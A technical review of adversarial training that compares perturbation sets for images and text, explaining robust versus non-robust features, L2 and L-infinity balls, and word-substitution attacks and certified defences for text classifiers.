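# Choosing what to perturb in adversarial training on text, and how the choice defines a robust feature

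## Adversarial training, perturbation sets and robust features

Adversarial training trains machine-learning models to work correctly on inputs that someone has deliberately altered. At each training step, a search procedure looks for the permitted alteration that most harms the model's performance, and the model then learns from the altered example instead of the original. The threat model specifies which alterations the attacker may make and how large they may be. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can switch the predicted class. The usual threat model for these classifiers allows any change to the pixel values up to a small maximum size.

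As a side effect of adversarial training, image classifiers tend to rely on features that a person can recognise, such as stripes, whereas ordinary classifiers often rely on patterns that look like noise. This interests people who study how neural networks work inside. The effect on language models is less clear, partly because text has no obvious counterpart to a small shift in pixel values. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a learned vector called a token embedding, and computes further vectors, called hidden activations, from the embeddings. An attacker might swap words or characters, or append a string of tokens found by optimisation. An attacker with access to the model's internals might also shift the embeddings or hidden activations directly.

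### The objective

Ordinary training searches for weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ; x, y) is a number that grows as the model's output on the input x departs from the correct label y. Adversarial training puts the worst permitted loss in the place of the loss on the original input:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ Δ(x) of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over examples (x, y) from the data, and Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to x. The altered inputs x + δ form the perturbation set of x, and the limit on the size of δ is its budget. The inner maximisation searches for the member of the perturbation set with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower that loss. For images, Δ is usually a ball of radius ε. An L2 ball contains every δ whose Euclidean length is at most ε, while an L-infinity ball contains every δ that changes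 no pixel value by more than ε.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the ball if the step has left it. An ordinary training step then uses the altered input. The worst δ changes with the weights, so it isn't obvious that training on the current one lowers the worst-case loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) justifies this training step with Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation. The theorem implies that, for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient of the loss at the inner maximiser gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Deep networks meet the theorem's conditions only roughly, and PGD finds only an approximate maximiser,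 so the better evidence is that the worst-case loss fell consistently during the paper's training runs.

This method needs a gradient to follow and an efficient way to project back into the perturbation set after each step. Both are available for pixels but not directly for tokens, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog", and x + δ has no meaning when x is a string. For text, the inner problem therefore becomes a search for the worst x′ in some set S(x) of altered strings, unless the attack perturbs embeddings or hidden activations, where addition is defined.

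### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave precise definitions that connect the attacker to what a model learns. They considered a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature, in their framework, is any function f from inputs to real numbers, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. How furry the animal in a picture looks is a feature in this sense, and so is a faint pixel pattern that no person would notice. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

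E[ y f(x) ] ≥ ρ

which means that it correlates with the correct label on unaltered data. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

E[ inf over δ ∈ Δ(x) of y f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

where "inf" is the lowest value to which the attacker can drive y f. The correlation must therefore survive the worst permitted change to every example. A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero and fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, so the attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. A feature whose correlation the attacker can only cancel sits on the border, and looser usage counts it as non-robust too.

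In ordinary training, the loss falls whenever the classifier picks up a useful (predictive) feature, even one that an attacker could flip. Ilyas and colleagues used an experiment on relabelled pictures to support the claim that image datasets contain many useful features that can be flipped. Adversarial training penalizes reliance on these features. The definitions do not match the intuition perfectly, because a combination of useful robust features and useless non-robust ones can count as a useful non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues concede this but argue that their experiments rule it out as an explanation of the results.

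Only the second condition includes the set Δ, so usefulness depends only on the feature and the dataset, while robustness also depends on what the attacker may do. For example, suppose the feature is a single input coordinate, f(x) = xᵢ, and the attacker can change each coordinate by at most ε. The worst change lowers y xᵢ by exactly ε, so a feature with usefulness ρ keeps a correlation of ρ − ε. The same feature on the same data is therefore robust when ε is below ρ and non-robust when ε is above it.

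In text, the kind of change an attacker can make matters as much as its size. Suppose the word "superb" in the first sentence of a film review predicts a favourable verdict. An attacker who can replace words with synonyms can remove it from every favourable review, so the feature is non-robust. If the attacker can only add tokens at the end, the first sentence does not change, so the feature is robust.

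The choice of Δ matters for interpretability because it influences which features a model keeps. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, proposed making this choice deliberately. If Δ contains changes that people are insensitive to, training against Δ gives the model some of the same insensitivities and pushes it towards the features that people use. They compared this to the convolutional layer, which builds insensitivity to shifts of the image into a network's architecture. Ilyas and colleagues made a related argument against trying to make explanations legible after training. If an ordinary model relies on features that look like noise, a technique that forces its explanations to look natural hides part of what the model uses, so an explanation that is both faithful and legible requires a change in training.

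### The evidence from image models

Engstrom and colleagues tested the idea on ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier. They trained it with and without an L2 adversary of radius 3.0 (on pixel values between 0 and 1), both on ImageNet and on a simplified version with nine broad classes. Their main test was inversion. The representation R(x) is the vector of activations in the network's last layer before the classification. Starting from a source image x₁, they searched for the change δ that minimises

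‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

where x₂ is an unrelated target image. With the ordinary network the search succeeded numerically and failed visually: the result had nearly the representation of the target and still looked like the source. With the robust network the result resembled the target. This held even when the target belonged to a class absent from the training data or was a structured random pattern.

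They also repeated the search with a limit on how far the image could move from its source. In the ordinary network, a small move brought the image's representation close to the target's. In the robust network, they found no close match until the limit was far larger than the training radius of 3.0, which suggests that training against small changes had altered the representation well beyond that radius.

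A second test maximised one coordinate of R at a time. In the robust network this produced recognisable patterns, and the same pattern appeared from different starting images and in the test photographs that activated the coordinate most strongly. The ordinary network produced patterns with no clear meaning. Apart from the distance measurements, the paper's evidence for legibility is pictures that the reader has to judge by eye. On the nine-class data, robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 98.01% to 92.39% and raised accuracy under attack from 4.74% to 81.91%. On full ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered images fell much further, from 76.13% to 57.90%.

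Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, measured the sparseness of attributions, which score how much each input coordinate contributed to the model's output. Their main attribution method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradient of the output along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one. They measured sparseness with the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a few coordinates account for most of the attribution. They compared L-infinity adversarial training with L1 regularisation, the usual way of making weights sparse, which penalises the sum of their absolute values. The gains and losses below are relative to ordinary training.

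| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy drop, adversarial | Gini gain, L1 penalty | Accuracy drop, L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom (tabular) | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase (tabular) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

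Adversarial training's advantage over the L1 penalty is large on the three image datasets, where the models were deep networks, and small or absent on the two tabular ones, where they were logistic regressions. Chalasani and colleagues explain the result for the logistic regressions. Suppose the loss is an increasing function g of −y⟨w, x⟩, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and ⟨w, x⟩ is the weighted sum of the inputs. The worst L-infinity change moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that lowers y⟨w, x⟩, which is against the sign of its weight when y = +1 and with that sign when y = −1. The loss then becomes g(ε‖w‖₁ − y⟨w, x⟩). Adversarial training therefore puts the L1 norm of the weights into the loss without an explicit penalty, which explains why the two methods perform alike on the tabular datasets.

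They also proved, for convex losses and under an independence assumption, that each training step on average shrinks the weights of coordinates whose correlation with the label is below ε. These are the non-robust coordinates in the calculation above. The proof covers only one-layer networks, so the result on deep networks remains an observation. Sparseness is also weaker than legibility, since a person may be unable to interpret even a short list of pixels.

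More recent evidence comes from CLIP, a pair of encoders that map images and captions into one shared vector space. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned only the image encoder of existing CLIP models, for two passes over ImageNet, against an L-infinity adversary of radius 4/255. One of their two methods uses no labels and penalises the distance between the original encoder's vector for a clean image and the new encoder's vector for the worst altered version. They then inverted the encoders much as Engstrom and colleagues had done, starting with a nearly uniform grey image and raising the cosine similarity between its vector and that of a target photograph. Inverting the robust encoders recovered subjects, colours and layout, and sometimes small lettering, while inverting ordinary CLIP produced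 noise.

Every model's reconstructions have a similarity of 0.99 or 1.00 to the originals when scored by that same model, even if they look like noise, so a model's own score doesn't show whether a reconstruction is legible. Croce and colleagues therefore also used other models to score reconstructions of 100 photographs. When DINO, an image encoder trained without captions, was used for scoring, reconstructions from ordinary CLIP had a mean similarity of 0.07 to the originals, while those from two robust versions of CLIP reached 0.43 and 0.49. With ordinary CLIP scoring DINO's reconstructions, the robust model again did better, at 0.52 compared with 0.26 for ordinary DINO.

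Some evidence also comes from human judgements. On a dataset of judgements about which of two images looks more like a third, one CLIP encoder matched the human choice in 87.2% of cases before adversarial fine-tuning and in 90.6% or 92.3% after it, depending on the method. Accuracy at ordinary classification fell, as it usually does with adversarial training.

Ordinary CLIP also produced interpretable pictures when the search for an image to match a caption used many randomly altered views of the image at once, though these pictures were worse than those from the robust encoders. So pictures from ordinary models are illegible partly because of the method used to produce them.

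Engstrom and colleagues trained with an L2 ball and the other two groups with L-infinity balls, so the link between robustness and legibility in vision does not depend on one exact shape of perturbation set. All three sets consist of small changes to pixels that people mostly fail to notice, which is all that the argument from shared insensitivities requires.

### The question for language models

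A reader commenting on Beth Barnes's forum post *Some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful* (2021) observed that adversarial training removes some non-robust features and that the remaining features tend to be clearer. The examples all came from vision networks, and the commenter wondered whether language models would show something similar.

The tests used on images do not transfer easily to text, because gradient descent on token embeddings usually produces vectors that match no token, while gradient descent on pixels produces an image that anyone can look at. Language model researchers therefore use other tools, and three terms from that work are needed here.

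In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, which makes the features interfere with each other. This is one explanation for why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an additional network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers read the passages that activate each direction most strongly, hoping that each direction corresponds to one recognisable feature.

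A circuit is a subgraph of a model's components, such as attention heads, that reproduces the model's behaviour on one task. Its faithfulness is how well it still reproduces that behaviour when researchers disable or replace everything outside it.

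## What the L2 ball does for images

The L2 ball, which allows any change to the pixels with a total Euclidean length of at most ε, settles several separate questions at once. It does this so easily for images that the number of questions is easy to overlook. For text, a substitute for the ball may settle some of them but not others. The list of questions below is this report's own, and it gives a common standard for judging the perturbation sets that researchers have tried on text.

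1. One rule serves every input. The same ε applies to a photograph of a dog and to a photograph of a lorry, so nobody has to write out the permitted changes for each image.
2. Every point in the ball is a possible input. Any grid of values between 0 and 1 is an image, provided the attack clips values that leave this range.
3. At a small radius the label stays the same. Adversarial training reuses the original label for the altered image, which makes sense only if a person would still give it that label.
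4. Gradients can search it. If a step takes δ outside the ball, multiplying δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ returns it to the nearest permitted point.
5. It contains no human list of what is meaningful. The formula does not mention fur, wheels or edges, so a trained model's preference for such features must have another origin.
6. Its scale comes from outside the model. Pixel values have a range before any network exists, so a radius of 3.0 permits the same changes against two different networks.

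The L-infinity ball serves the same purposes, and its projection is even simpler because it only clips each coordinate. But how well the search works depends on how the problem is formulated. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), an attack that added ‖δ‖∞ to the loss as a penalty worked very poorly. The penalty acts only on the largest entry of δ, so gradient descent shrinks that entry while another grows, then does the reverse.

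Radii are also comparable only within one norm and one image size. The corners of an L-infinity ball of radius ε lie at a Euclidean distance of ε√d from its centre, where d is the number of pixel values. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) points out that this distance can be large in high dimensions. For a radius of 8/255, the distance is about 1.7 on the 32×32 colour images of CIFAR-10 and about 12 on 224×224 colour images.

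### The worst case for a linear score

A linear score shows which features the ball favours. Let f(x) = w·x, the sum of the input values weighted by w, and let the label y be +1 or −1. The score is on the correct side when y w·x is positive. A change δ adds y w·δ to this quantity. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, y w·δ cannot fall below −‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, which inside the ball is at least −ε‖w‖₂. The change δ = −εyw/‖w‖₂ reaches that limit, so

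min over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of y w·(x + δ) = y w·x − ε‖w‖₂

The attacker gains the same amount, ε‖w‖₂, on every image. By convention, a feature has variance one, so w must have length 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the images along the direction of w, measured in pixel values. A feature with usefulness ρ (its correlation with the label on unaltered data) therefore keeps a worst-case correlation of ρ − ε/σ.

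Suppose two features each have a usefulness of 0.6. One is strong, a broad pattern of light and dark with σ = 4, and the other is weak, a faint texture with σ = 0.2.

| Feature | Length of w | Worst case, ε = 0.1 | Worst case, ε = 0.5 | Worst case, ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (σ = 4) | 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.475 | −0.15 |
| Weak (σ = 0.2) | 5 | 0.1 | −1.9 | −14.4 |

Ordinary training favors neither of these features. Adversarial training at a radius of 0.5 strongly favors the broad pattern, because the attacker can reverse the faint texture but barely change the broad pattern. Reversal begins at ε = ρσ, which is 2.4 for the broad pattern and 0.12 for the faint texture. This threshold is half the pixel distance between the two classes' average images along the feature's direction. A linear feature is therefore robust under an L2 ball if it separates the classes widely in pixel space.

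Near any one image, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear map, though it has no single w for all images. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) links L2 adversarial training to a penalty on the spectral norm of that map, the largest factor by which it stretches a small change in the input.

### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues derived an exact formula for the attacker's effect on the learned features in one case. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x comes from a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood and predicts the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

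The inverse covariance defines the Mahalanobis distance. This distance measures a displacement relative to the usual variation in its direction, but the attacker's budget counts every direction equally. According to the paper's first theorem, this mismatch makes the classifier vulnerable. For a fixed total variance, the attacker can add the least loss when the variance is the same in all directions.

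The theorem replaces the attacker's fixed radius with a penalty C on the size of the change. A direction with variance s then adds (Cs/(Cs − 1))² − 1 to the loss. With C = 200 and two directions of variance 1 and 0.01, the first adds about 0.01 and the second adds 3, so nearly all the vulnerability comes from the direction in which the data hardly vary.

Robust training, in which the learner minimises the worst loss within an L2 ball, leaves the estimate of the mean unchanged. The covariance becomes

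Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ is close to zero for a small ε and grows with it. If 1/λ is zero, the formula returns Σ. With 1/λ = 0.1, the variance of 1 becomes about 1.19 and the variance of 0.01 becomes about 0.137. The classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance. For equal means, the ordinary classifier puts 100 times as much weight on the low-variance direction as on the other, and the robust classifier only about 8.7 times as much.

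The attacker's metric mixes with that of the data rather than replacing it, and the attacker's budget sets the proportions. The formula holds for budgets below some threshold. It solves a slightly relaxed version of the problem, and the error from this relaxation vanishes as the dimension grows.

The example also suggests why gradients can be legible. The gradient of the classifier's score points along Σ⁻¹μ, while the visible difference between the classes, the vector between their means, points along μ. The angle between these directions shrinks toward zero as the learned covariance approaches a multiple of the identity. In the two-direction example, the largest possible angle falls from about 79 degrees to about 53.

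Ilyas and colleagues therefore read robust training as a prior against features whose geometry differs from the L2 metric. The mathematical definition of the L2 metric does not make it match human perception, so robust image features must be legible partly because pixel distance fits human vision. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that robust features in other kinds of data do not align in the same way with patterns people can perceive. The fit is loose even for images, since networks are still far less robust than human vision after a decade of work, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026).

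### How the norm changes the features

The linear calculation carries over to other balls with the dual norm in place of ‖w‖₂. The dual of L2 is L2 itself, and the dual of L-infinity is L1, which is why the L1 norm appeared in the calculation by Chalasani and colleagues. Suppose one w has a weight of 0.01 on each of 10,000 pixel values and another has a weight of 1 on a single pixel value, so that both have Euclidean length 1. An L2 attacker lowers both scores by ε. An L-infinity attacker lowers the concentrated score by ε and the spread-out score by 100ε. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that in high dimensions many tiny changes that all push the same way can shift a score a long way. L-infinity training should therefore favour features that use few pixels, while the number of pixels should not matter under L2 training.

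Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They first built a two-dimensional problem with a central square in which both labels are equally likely, so the data do not determine where the class boundary should run there. After L-infinity training, parts of the boundary in the square ran parallel to the axes, and on those parts the gradient has only one nonzero coordinate. After L2 training, the boundary ran roughly along the diagonal.

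One experiment measured the Hoyer sparsity of input gradients in ResNet-18 image classifiers adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at several radii. This score runs from 0, when all entries have the same magnitude, to 1, when only one entry is non-zero, and it does not depend on the gradient's scale. Sparsity rose with the radius under L-infinity training. Under L2 training it fell slightly as the radius grew, although the training did affect accuracy under attack. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights directly, also had little effect on sparsity.

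Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer and a variant of adversarial training that matches the standard kind only for certain losses. It shows that, as the data and the width grow and the radius shrinks, training selects a classifier that is as accurate as possible and keeps the sum of a complexity term and the average dual norm of its gradient low. The experiments on deeper networks agree with this result, but the proof doesn't cover them. The gradients are "sparse" only in the sense that most entries are close to zero, since very few are exactly zero.

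This limits what we can conclude from the sparse attributions that Chalasani and colleagues measured, since the sparseness is probably specific to the L-infinity ball. Legibility is less specific to the choice of ball and doesn't require adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that following the gradient of a target class also produces images resembling that class under randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's predictions over random noise added to the input. The noise is normally distributed and, like the L2 ball, favours no direction in pixel space.

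The choice of norm also affects comparisons between trained models, though less. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) compares image networks as models of the brain. Switching from L2 to L-infinity attacks changed the exact ranking of the models by sensitivity, but under both norms, models without adversarial training became sensitive at very small budgets, while the robust ones stayed more stable.

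### How the radius changes the features

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, measured how legibility changes as the radius grows. They compared each classifier's input gradient with the score of a diffusion model, which is a type of image generator. The score is the direction in which an image becomes more probable. Their similarity measure matches human judgements well. On CIFAR-10, similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. The pattern was the same for L2 adversarial training and two other methods of making a classifier robust, and it also appeared on a 64×64 version of ImageNet.

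They explain the peak by separating noise along the directions in which natural images vary from noise outside those directions. They estimated the directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. Moderate robust training made the classifiers less sensitive to noise outside these directions and left their sensitivity to noise within them roughly constant. Stronger training reduced both sensitivities, and accuracy fell steeply. A radius can therefore be too large for legibility as well as for accuracy. The evidence is indirect because they used a diffusion model in place of an ideal classifier, which nobody has.

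Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, show more directly how the features themselves change. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at different L2 radii and used each one to rebuild the test images from unrelated images, with the same kind of inversion as Engstrom and colleagues. Each rebuilt image should carry only the features that a classifier of that radius uses. They then tested a classifier trained at radius 1/2 on the rebuilt images. Its accuracy was 18.2% on images rebuilt at radius 1/16, 70.5% at 1/4, 86.5% at 1/2 and 70.0% at 1. Most of what the 1/16 classifier relied on was therefore of little use to the 1/2 classifier. The effect was much weaker with a smaller network on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where accuracies were between 46.1% and 56.0%.

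A larger radius can also remove features that people would want to keep. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), models trained at larger radii learn fewer features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and lorries. Some conclusions are less sensitive to the radius. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) doubled the L-infinity radius that separates robust from non-robust features, from 4/255 to 8/255. Robust models lost a little accuracy, and models that had only non-robust features to learn from still performed well above chance.

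### Where the ball fails on images

Robustness inside a ball does not extend far beyond it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work showing that a model trained on MNIST's handwritten digits against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 has very little robustness to changes of 0.4. The paper also cites findings that robustness to one kind of small change can reduce robustness to another.

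Their own experiments test the assumption that the label stays the same. They moved each of 100 MNIST digits towards the nearest digit of another class, within a fixed L-infinity radius, and showed the results to 40 people. They counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of those people agreed on a new label. At a radius of 0.4, 37% of these alterations succeeded, as did 88% of a further set that one of the researchers had made by hand.

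One published model is proven to classify 87% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the model gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with the human evaluators 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it counts the original label as the right answer even when people no longer see that digit. Among the digits whose human label changed after alterations at radius 0.3, an undefended model agreed with people on 33% and a model trained at that radius agreed on none, though the sample was small.

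A radius of 0.4 is nearly half a pixel's full range, far more than the 4/255 or 8/255 usually used on photographs. A change can be visible even when it is much too small to alter the label. In the trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people mostly missed small perturbations but easily noticed those of 8/255.

For L2, Tramèr and colleagues give an illustration instead of a human study. They replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of Euclidean length 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible, so any L2 ball that contains all such noise also contains the pineapple. Engstrom and colleagues trained on ImageNet at a radius of 3.0, well below 19, but covering a small object changes fewer pixels and so takes a smaller L2 change. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018)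 had already discouraged the use of L2 for a similar reason. In one example, images of other classes were closer to the original than a noisy copy of it was.

A better distance would be hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance under which images with the same label are always closer together than images with different labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Given such a distance, one could classify any image by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

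The ball also separates robust from non-robust features differently than a person would. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well, even under L-infinity changes of 0.4, yet it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Conversely, Springer and colleagues argue that many non-robust features respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a cat's whiskers. They trained a classifier on images in which the non-robust features matched the assigned label and the robust ones matched a wrong class. On nine-class ImageNet pictures rebuilt from robust features alone, it still scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, against about 11% for guessing. On CIFAR-10 the margin over guessing was only one to four percentage points. Some of what the classifier had learned from non-robust features therefore also responded to robust patterns, as expected if the two overlap.

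## Word and token substitutions

Replacing a word with a near-synonym is the obvious text counterpart to a small change in pixel values, since a review that calls a film a "movie" still reaches the same verdict. To turn this idea into a perturbation set, each position i in a sentence x gets a substitution set S(x, i), a list of the words that may stand there, including the original one. The perturbation set of a sentence with n words is the product of these lists:

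S(x) = S(x, 1) × S(x, 2) × … × S(x, n)

The attacker chooses each word independently from a list of the original and its substitutes, so a sentence of 20 words with 8 substitutes each has 9²⁰ versions, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) counted a median of 10³¹ versions per film review in the IMDB dataset and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

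Many attacks also limit the number of words that may change. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes such an attack with one set of on-off variables that marks at most k positions to change and another that picks a substitute at each. With k = 3, the 20-word sentence has only 596,001 versions. Jia and colleagues note that without such a limit the set of versions resembles an L-infinity ball, because the attacker can change every word a little.

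A linear score shows what training against this set rewards. Suppose a classifier adds up one weight w(v) for each word v in the review, and the label y is +1 or −1. The choices at different positions do not interact, so the attacker's total gain is

sum over i of [ y w(xᵢ) − min over v ∈ S(x, i) of y w(v) ]

If "superb" has weight 2.0 and its substitutes "excellent" and "splendid" have weights 1.6 and 0.3, the attacker gains 1.7 by replacing "superb" with "splendid" in a favourable review. Giving all three words the weight 2.0 reduces the gain to zero. Against an L2 ball of radius ε, the attacker gains ε‖w‖₂, which grows with the size of every weight. With substitutions, the gain depends only on differences in weight between a word and its substitutes. Training therefore evens out the weights of listed synonyms but doesn't penalise the weight of a word with no substitutes.

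### Building the lists

Jia and colleagues adapted their lists of substitutes from an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm. For each word, they took the eight nearest neighbours within a distance limit in a space of counter-fitted word vectors. Counter-fitting adjusts ordinary word vectors to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. They then used a language model to reject any substitute that made the text much less probable.

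The earlier attack recomputed its lists of allowed substitutes after every swap, so one swap could allow or forbid others, and repeated swaps at one position could drift from the original meaning. Jia and colleagues computed the lists once, from the original sentence, and allowed one swap per position. They applied the language-model filter only in testing, so they trained the models against a larger set of substitutions than they tested them on.

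Other attacks take their candidates from WordNet or HowNet, two databases of word meanings. More recent ones use a masked language model, which predicts words from their context. *TextGrad*, for example, runs the whole sentence through such a model and takes the most probable tokens at each position.

### Searching for the worst sentence

Nobody can try 10¹⁹ sentences at each training step. *HotFlip* (2017) introduced a shortcut, mainly for models that read individual characters, with the aim of making adversarial training affordable. It represents the word at position i by a vector with a 1 in that word's entry and 0 everywhere else. Replacing word a with word b lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1, so to first order the loss changes by

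∂L/∂xᵢ,b − ∂L/∂xᵢ,a

If the model looks up embeddings e_a and e_b for the two words, the score for replacing a with b at position i is gᵢ · (e_b − e_a), where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. One forward and one backward pass give the score of every swap at every position. Testing the 160 single swaps in the 20-word example directly would take 160 forward passes. To make several changes, the method keeps the K best sequences of swaps after each step, which takes on the order of K·r passes for r steps, according to *White-to-Black* (2019).

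HotFlip needs extra limits to work on words, because the highest-scoring swap often changes the meaning. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that the original method required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between the two words' embeddings. The formulation in *OutFlip* (2021) also requires the two words to be the same part of speech. GCG, which searches for strings to append to a prompt, reuses HotFlip's swap score.

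The score estimates the loss after a swap by extrapolating linearly from one embedding to the other. Embeddings can be far apart, so the best-scoring swap may not be the most harmful one. Jia and colleagues report that character models trained against a fast heuristic attack of this kind still failed against a slower search.

Most attacks on words query the model without using gradients. The widely used TextFooler ranks words by how much the probability of the correct class drops when each is removed, then replaces them greedily in that order. A genetic search keeps a population of altered sentences and repeatedly mutates and combines them. TextFooler's published success rates were higher than the genetic attack's, but Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found that the genetic search was better when both obeyed the same constraints.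 TextFooler had succeeded more often because it accepted looser substitutes.

*TextGrad* most closely resembles PGD. It lets the on-off variables take any value between 0 and 1, follows the gradient, projects back onto the permitted region and then samples actual words from the result. It also penalises text to which a language model assigns low probability. Hou and colleagues used it to attack two versions of BERT, a transformer pretrained as a masked language model, on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. One version had ordinary training, and the other was also trained on adversarial examples from TextFooler.

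| Attack | Success, ordinary training | Success, trained on TextFooler's examples |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.8% | 43.6% |
| BERT-Attack (masked-model candidates) | 86.4% | 76.4% |
| BAE (masked-model candidates) | 86.6% | 77.5% |
| TextGrad | 93.5% | 81.8% |

Training on TextFooler's examples nearly halved TextFooler's success rate but lowered the other three attacks' rates by only 9 to 12 percentage points. The attacks differ in their lists and their search procedures, so the table does not show which difference matters more.

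The time attacks take also changes what "adversarial training" means for text. *TextGrad* took 3.65 seconds per sentence on average, or about seven hours for one pass over 6,920 training sentences. Researchers therefore usually attack a finished model, add the sentences that fool it to the training data and train again, repeating this a few times, rather than generating new worst-case examples at every training step as they do for images.

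### Convex hulls and interval bounds

Another approach is to search the convex hull of a substitution set, which consists of all weighted averages of its members' embeddings, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The hull is continuous and contains every substitute, so an attack can search it using gradients, but most of its points are not the embedding of any word.

Jia and colleagues used a cruder region, for which they could compute a guarantee. For each coordinate j of the embedding at position i, they took the lowest and highest values among the substitutes:

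ℓᵢⱼ = min over v ∈ S(x, i) of φ(v)ⱼ  and  uᵢⱼ = max over v ∈ S(x, i) of φ(v)ⱼ

where φ(v) is the vector of word v. These intervals form a box around the substitutes. Interval bound propagation carries the box through the network one operation at a time. If a unit computes a·z + b, its output lies within |a|·(u − ℓ)/2 of a·(ℓ + u)/2 + b, where |a| contains the absolute values of the weights. For attention, the upper bound on one word's weight combines the highest possible score for that word with the lowest possible scores for all the others. The last step gives an upper bound on the loss for every sentence in the set, and training minimises a mixture of this bound and the ordinary loss.

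The bound can be loose. For example, if a word and its only substitute have the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0), a unit that adds the two coordinates gives 1 for both words and for every point in their convex hull. But the box around them also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the computed interval runs from 0 to 2. To tighten it, Jia and colleagues added a trainable layer that rearranges the word vectors before the boxes are drawn. Without this layer, they could certify at most 52.2% of the IMDB development reviews with a convolutional network.

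They mainly compared their method with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which adds randomly altered sentences to the training data. The IMDB models below are convolutional networks. The SNLI models average or add word vectors, ignoring word order, and classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Training | IMDB, under attack | IMDB, certified | SNLI, under attack | SNLI, certified |
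|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| Augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The true worst-case accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under the genetic attack, which can miss the worst sentence. For the models trained with bounds, these two figures are close, so the models' robustness to this set of substitutions is known almost exactly. Random augmentation did much worse on IMDB than on SNLI, where the attacker could change only one short sentence. Training with bounds lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

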